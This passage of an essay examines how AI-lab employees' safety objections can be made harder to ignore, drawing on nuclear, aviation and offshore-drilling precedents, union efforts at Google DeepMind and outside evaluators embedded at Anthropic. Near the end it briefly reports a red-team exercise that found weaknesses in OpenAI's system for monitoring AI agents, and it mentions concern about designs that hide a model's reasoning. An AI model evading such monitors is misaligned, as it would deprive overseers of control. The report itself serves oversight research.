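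*Coordinated Pausing* cites a 2023 poll of 51 experts in which 93 percent agreed that AI laboratories should pause development if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. This is only indirect evidence, because the statement did not mention rivals. A respondent could agree with it and still think that her own company should carry on if nobody else paused.

A better survey would ask staff to estimate d, and to say whether their company should slow down alone and whether it should slow down if its main rivals did too. Someone persuaded by the race argument would oppose slowing down alone, support slowing down together, and give a high estimate of d. Someone who is merely afraid to speak up might want the company to slow down in either case but not say so where a manager could find out.

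Researchers can get around that fear with a list experiment. They show half the staff four harmless statements and ask only how many they agree with. The other half see the same four and a fifth, "My company should slow down even if its rivals do not". If the first group agrees with 2.0 statements on average and the second with 2.4, about 40 percent of staff must agree with the fifth, though nobody has revealed which statements they chose. If only 15 percent agree with it under their own names, about 25 percent of staff are keeping the view to themselves.

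Sudden rule changes would also help show whether fear of retaliation or belief in a race keeps staff quiet. If a state gave all AI staff strong protection from retaliation and objections rose sharply, fear had been holding people back. If nothing changed until rivals signed a pact that inspectors could check, the race had been the reason. OpenAI came close to a test in May 2024, when it stopped threatening to take back the vested shares of people who criticised it. The "Right to Warn" letter appeared within weeks, which suggests that the threat had kept some people quiet, although Kokotajlo had already refused OpenAI's terms and would have spoken anyway.

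Some employees may be sincerely persuaded for reasons that have little to do with the evidence, as Zarkesh came to think he had been. Researchers could find out how common this is by asking the same people to estimate d while they hold unvested shares and again after they have left. If the estimates fall when nothing about the rivals has changed, the shares or like-minded colleagues probably influenced the earlier estimates.

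## Which arrangements make staff objections harder to ignore?

Some staff keep quiet out of fear, and others because they believe their firm is in a race. The nuclear, aviation and oil industries designed their arrangements to deal with fear, not belief in a race. Two newer attempts come from the AI industry: a union drive at Google DeepMind and outside evaluators with desks at Anthropic.

### Protected reporting

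The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, forbids plant owners to retaliate against workers who raise safety concerns. It also forbids contracts that discourage workers from talking to the agency. Since a policy statement in 1996, the NRC has expected owners to maintain a "safety conscious work environment", in which staff feel free to speak. This is not a binding rule, though inspectors ask about it.

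A worker at a US nuclear plant can take a concern to a supervisor, to the plant's own concerns programme or to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). If she goes to the NRC, its staff record the concern as an allegation, then inspect the plant or ask the owner to explain, and write to her with their findings. They try to keep her name from the owner. If the owner punishes her, she can seek reinstatement and back pay through the Department of Labor, and the NRC can separately fine the owner.

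The NRC receives hundreds of allegations a year, but the number for any one plant is hard to interpret because it can reflect how dangerous the plant is, how much its staff trust the regulator, and how afraid they are to report problems. The NRC therefore also looks for signs of fear among staff. In March 2016 it told the Tennessee Valley Authority in a letter that operators at its Watts Bar plant did not feel free to raise safety concerns.

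The best evidence that this system can change a firm's conduct comes from Millstone, a plant with three reactors in Connecticut. George Galatis, an engineer there, had complained for years about how the owner moved used fuel. In March 1996 Time put his story on its cover, and all three reactors were soon out of service. That October the NRC ordered the owner to produce a plan for handling employees' concerns and to have an independent firm oversee it. The owner could not sell power from Millstone again until it had satisfied the NRC that, among other things, its staff could raise concerns. The first reactor restarted in July 1998, nearly two years after the order. But it took a magazine cover story to bring about these changes, and the NRC had itself overlooked the practice Galatis complained about.

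The same protections did not prevent a near-disaster at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. In 2002 workers there found that acid had eaten through the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The owner's investigation blamed managers for putting production first. Protecting staff who report dangers helps only if somebody recognises a danger and thinks reporting it is worth the trouble.

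Aviation has a gentler system, in which pilots report errors to NASA, an agency with no power to punish them. It began after a TWA jet flew into a Virginia mountain in December 1974, killing 92 people. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had nearly made the same mistake on the same approach. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. After the crash, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) invited pilots to report such errors, but few wanted to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over collecting the reports in 1976.

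NASA removes names and identifying details before anyone else sees a report. A pilot who reports a violation within ten days also gets limited immunity: the FAA may still record the violation, but it will not fine her or suspend her licence. This immunity applies if the violation was inadvertent, involved no crime or accident and did not show that she was unfit to fly, and if the FAA has not found her in violation in the previous five years.

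NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, so the immunity for people who report clearly gets them to talk. NASA sends warnings to the FAA, airlines and manufacturers, but the number of accidents the system has prevented is harder to estimate because better engines, instruments and training also made flying safer over the same decades.

Limited immunity protects people who report their own mistakes. It would help an AI engineer who had accidentally given a model internet access during a test, but would do little for one who thought her managers had deliberately cut the testing short.

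This kind of reporting should hold up fairly well even when staff believe their firm is in a race, because a near-miss report takes an hour and stops nothing. An engineer who badly wants her firm to win still has reason to learn how another firm's test went wrong. Anonymity would be harder to preserve than in aviation, where thousands of crews fly the same routes. If only five companies train the largest models, a reader could often guess which one a report came from. The NRC's methods cost a firm more, since it can keep a plant shut, but they bind all American owners and so don't put one at a disadvantage against another. An American AI regulator with the same powers would also treat American companies alike, but it could put them at a disadvantage against Chinese ones.

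### Stop-work authority

Many dangerous workplaces let any worker halt a job that seems unsafe. BP and Transocean both had such a policy on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig BP had hired from Transocean to drill in the Gulf of Mexico. On 20 April 2010, gas from the well exploded on the rig and killed 11 people.

Hours earlier the crew had tested whether the cement at the bottom of the well was holding. They lowered the pressure inside the well and watched whether it rose again, which would mean that oil and gas were leaking in. It rose to 1,400 pounds per square inch in the drill pipe but stayed at zero in a second pipe. Someone suggested that a "bladder effect" explained the difference, BP's supervisors on the rig accepted this, and the crew went on replacing heavy drilling mud with lighter seawater. Experts later told the presidential commission on the oil spill that the bladder effect did not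 exist.

Most of the crew never saw those readings, but everyone who did had the authority to stop work. They seem to have carried on mainly because they thought they could explain the readings. Neither the companies nor the government had a standard procedure for interpreting the test, so nobody could point to a figure and say that the well had failed the test.

Fear may also have played a part. In a survey on the rig a few weeks before the explosion, 46 percent of crew members said some of the workforce feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. The well was about six weeks behind schedule, and the rig cost BP around $1 million a day.

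At that price, stopping for six hours to repeat the test would have cost about $250,000. The disaster cost BP about $65 billion. For the firm, stopping was worthwhile if the chance of a blowout was more than

$250,000 ÷ $65,000,000,000 ≈ 1 in 260,000

A worker who stops a job over a safety concern will annoy his boss and delay everybody if he is wrong, and if he is right, he will probably never be able to prove it.

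Since 2013, American rules have required offshore operators to let anyone on board stop work when there is imminent danger, without fear of reprisal. The crew of the Deepwater Horizon already had that right on paper. Toyota's factories suggest that raising a problem must also be routine enough to take no courage. Assembly workers there pull a cord many times a shift to report faults. A team leader comes over, and the line stops only if they can't fix the problem before the car leaves that part of the line.

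Employees' belief that their company is in a race weakens stop-work authority more than it weakens reporting, because stopping work causes a delay. An employee who thinks a worse rival is weeks behind may let a doubtful test pass for what she considers good reasons. A company could reduce the problem by deciding in advance which results will halt a training run, so that the employee on duty does not have to weigh the race during the run. Short stops are also easier to defend than long ones, since a pause of a few hours gives a rival almost no advantage.

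### Promises that take effect only together

Many people would object if they knew others would join them, but don't want to go first. In *Information Escrows*, Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic (2012) propose letting people deposit complaints with a trusted intermediary, which passes a complaint on only if a set number of others complain about the same person or problem. Otherwise, nobody else learns of the complaint. Since 2015, the non-profit Callisto has offered American students a version of this for reporting sexual assault.

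A letter can work in the same way. Suppose that 80 researchers at an AI company want to publish a warning, and that the company will react by dismissing three of the signers, chosen more or less at random. Each person dismissed loses $1 million in pay and shares. With n signers, the expected loss for each is

$3,000,000 ÷ n (for n of at least 3)

Each researcher would accept an expected loss of $50,000. If the letter is open from the start, the first few signers will almost certainly be fired unless others follow quickly, so nobody signs and 80 people conclude that their colleagues don't care.

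Now suppose that an intermediary keeps the names sealed until 60 people have signed. Each signer's name either stays secret or appears beside at least 59 others, in which case her expected loss is at most $50,000, so it is safe for all of them to sign. Once the letter is public, the remaining 20 can add their names too, which lowers each signer's expected loss to $37,500.

| Names needed | Expected loss at release | What happens |
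|---|---|---|
| 20 | $150,000 | Too risky, so nobody signs |
| 60 | $50,000 | The letter appears, and the other 20 can join |
| 100 | $30,000 | Only 80 would sign, so the names stay sealed |

The right threshold depends on how harshly the company would respond. Google dismissed at least 28 people after the 2024 sit-ins. If this company were willing to dismiss 30, the letter would need 600 names, far more than the 80 people who agree with it.

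The intermediary also has to check who is signing. If managers could add 20 false names, the letter would appear with only 40 real signers, each facing an expected loss of $75,000.

There is little evidence that escrows change what institutions do. They also work badly for some dangers. If a test engineer is the only person who has seen a failed result, nobody else can file a matching report, and a regulator's hotline is better for her because the danger continues while she waits for a match.

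A pledge to act once enough people have signed is weaker than a letter that is published at that point, because the letter requires nothing more of its signers. The Free State Project asked American libertarians to pledge that they would move to New Hampshire within five years once 20,000 people had signed. It reached 20,000 in February 2016, but only about 6,200 had moved by May 2022. Employees who pledge to resign must likewise hand in their notice after the threshold is met, when their colleagues may be having second thoughts.

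A threshold within one company does nothing about race belief, but a threshold across companies might. In the earlier example, stopping alone raises the world's risk by half a percentage point, while stopping together lowers it by 3.5 points. An engineer who accepts those numbers should refuse to sign a pledge that binds only her own firm's staff, but should be glad to sign one that binds her only if most of the researchers at the main rivals also sign. "We Will Not Be Divided", the 2026 letter from Google and OpenAI staff, did not commit anyone to refuse work. Researchers in China would be much harder to include, and other signers would have little reason to trust a pledge those researchers made while the Chinese government was watching.

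### The union drive at Google DeepMind

Unions have long used the ballot as a threshold. Staff at Google DeepMind's London offices began organising in February 2025, when Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which summarises a WIRED report. In May 2026 the laboratory's members of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) voted 98 percent in favour of seeking recognition, which would oblige Google to bargain with them. Fortune pointed out that there had been no vote among DeepMind's staff as a whole.

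Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* reports that the organisers want Google to end the use of its AI by Israel and the US military, restore the weapons pledge, create an independent ethics body, and give each employee the right to refuse projects on moral grounds.

That last demand would make refusal an ordinary request for other work rather than an act of defiance. Managers could still give the task to a colleague, but an engineer could refuse it without first deciding whether she could afford to lose her job. Managers would also learn how many people objected to a project before it began.

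Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily and offered talks through Acas, Britain's public conciliation service. The talks produced no agreement. John Chadfield of the CWU told WIRED that management had treated the talks as a "box-ticking exercise". Google DeepMind's spokesman, Tom Hewett, said the company had acted in good faith and had listened to those who wanted a union and those who did not.

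On 12 November the CWU and another union, Unite, applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the public body that can order an employer to recognise a union. They presumably waited for the law to change, since new rules apply to applications from 30 October, according to the committee's guidance, *Statutory Recognition*. Unions no longer have to show at the outset that a majority is likely to support them, and a simple majority of those who vote is now enough (Nwaneke 2026, *Employment Rights Act 2025*). Before the change, that majority also had to include at least 40 percent of everyone in the group.

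The rule change makes a large difference if many people don't vote. Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, puts the group at 1,200 people, although WIRED's figure was about 1,000. In a group of 1,200, the union would have needed 480 votes under the old rule. If half of them vote, it now needs 301.

Statutory recognition, however, would let the union bargain only over pay, hours and holidays. *Trade Unions*, an Oxford University Press chapter for law students, notes that this includes rostering but not pensions. According to Steinhorn, DeepMind's lawyers argue that it also excludes whether staff may refuse particular contracts or technologies, and on the wording they seem to be right. An order from the committee would therefore not give the organisers what they most want.

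Staff could still get a right of refusal by agreement. The *Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992* lets a union and an employer add to the subjects they bargain over, and a voluntary deal can cover how the employer allocates work, as Lewis Silkin's *Trade Union Recognition* (2026) explains. Most such deals are binding "in honour only", so a union cannot sue over a breach. But some of their terms can become part of each employee's contract, which the employee can enforce in court. A right of refusal would therefore protect an engineer much more if Google agreed to write it into her contract.

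Google has little reason to agree to staff demands unless a dispute would harm it more. In The National's *Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military* (2026), one organiser said staff might hold a "research strike" and stop improving Gemini, Google's chatbot. That could hurt Google, but it is legally risky. British law protects strikes over pay, conditions and the allocation of work, but not strikes that are mainly political. A strike over who does military work might be protected, while one over whether Google should have military customers might not.

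It's hard to predict how DeepMind's ballot will go. In November staff at the British offices of Rockstar Games, which makes Grand Theft Auto, voted against union recognition by 75.3 to 24.7 percent on a turnout of 93.2 percent, according to Inquisitr's *Rockstar Games' U.K. staff vote 75.3% against union recognition* (2026). Rockstar's union had also been confident enough to ask for a vote. If DeepMind's staff vote no, the same unions cannot apply again for three years. On 1 December Steinhorn expected a vote soon, but no date was public.

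The union drive may already have had some effect. Employees told Steinhorn that managers had been "timid" about opposing it, especially since Sofia Liguori's public resignation, and that Google was looking at removing the lifelong ban on criticism from existing contracts as well as new ones. But these employees supported the union and may have been inclined to credit it, and the publicity around Liguori's resignation alone could explain the change in the contracts.

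Employees who believe their company is in a race with its rivals should find it easier to support a right to refuse work than a demand to stop it. An engineer who thinks Google must keep up can support her colleague's right to work on something else, since the project will go ahead anyway. For the same reason, the right would do little to make the project less dangerous. A strike to slow down Gemini would lose the support of anyone who thought a worse company would benefit. The organisers hope that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic in Britain will copy them. If those staff did, unions could in principle ask for the same limits at several companies at once, although the research could still move to California.

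### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic announced its first such contract, with METR, on 15 October. Six METR employees now have desks, company laptops and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment staff, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report. They cannot see customers' data or legally privileged documents. METR can publish its findings about risks, incidents and practices without Anthropic's approval, although Anthropic may remove material in a few narrow categories. METR may say publicly that it disagrees with a removal.

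Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, does narrow reviews and needs permission to publish. A middle tier of evaluators will see more and won't need permission to publish. Reuters reported earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, to protect trade secrets. METR's terms suggest that Anthropic accepted less control than it had sought.

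Anthropic's arrangement with METR includes a minor term that may be the most useful one for staff. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, the company encourages its employees to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues. An employee with a worry can now describe it to someone in the office who does not report to her chief executive, without breaking any confidentiality rule. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, at least one of them over how he had communicated with METR, shows why the permission needs to be explicit.

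Anthropic's employees can lawfully take their concerns to METR only because Anthropic allows it, since whistleblower laws mostly cover reports to officials and managers. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, the permission excludes model architecture, which Anthropic shares with the evaluators only after internal approval, when it thinks the stakes justify it. An employee who feared that a new design would hide a model's reasoning would need that approval before she could explain why.

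An employee may also not want colleagues to see her talking to the evaluators. METR has proposed that companies allow private interviews with staff. This would help a great deal, especially if the evaluators chose whom to interview, because an interview would then not reveal who had complained.

The company still chooses its evaluators and can presumably decline to renew their contract. Anthropic says evaluators must not own shares in it or depend on it financially. METR's record gives some reason to trust its independence. Before METR had this access, its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low.

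Six evaluators may not be enough. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs says they "cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and will spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents. His company sells security services, so he may be inclined to want more auditors. If he is right, though, staff matter more, because an employee who knows which document to read can save the evaluators weeks.

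According to METR, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research finished a three-week attempt in October to defeat the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents, and they found several new weaknesses. This single exercise was much narrower than what Anthropic has agreed to.

It is too early to say whether embedded evaluators change what a company does. They can publish their findings but can't halt a training run. Still, they may work better than the other arrangements in this section when employees believe their firm is in a race. Talking to evaluators doesn't slow the firm down, so an employee who wants it to win has no reason to keep concerns from them.

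Evaluators might even weaken the belief itself. If each company races partly because it cannot tell whether the others are being careful, trustworthy public reports from inside all of them would supply some of the missing information. Rivals would have to rely on published reports because METR's team at Anthropic cannot privately pass on what it learns, and even METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects have no access to the team's work. An Anthropic engineer who worries about OpenAI or Google would need evaluators with the same access at those companies. One who worries about China would need them inside Chinese companies too, and none of the arrangements announced so far includes a Chinese company.
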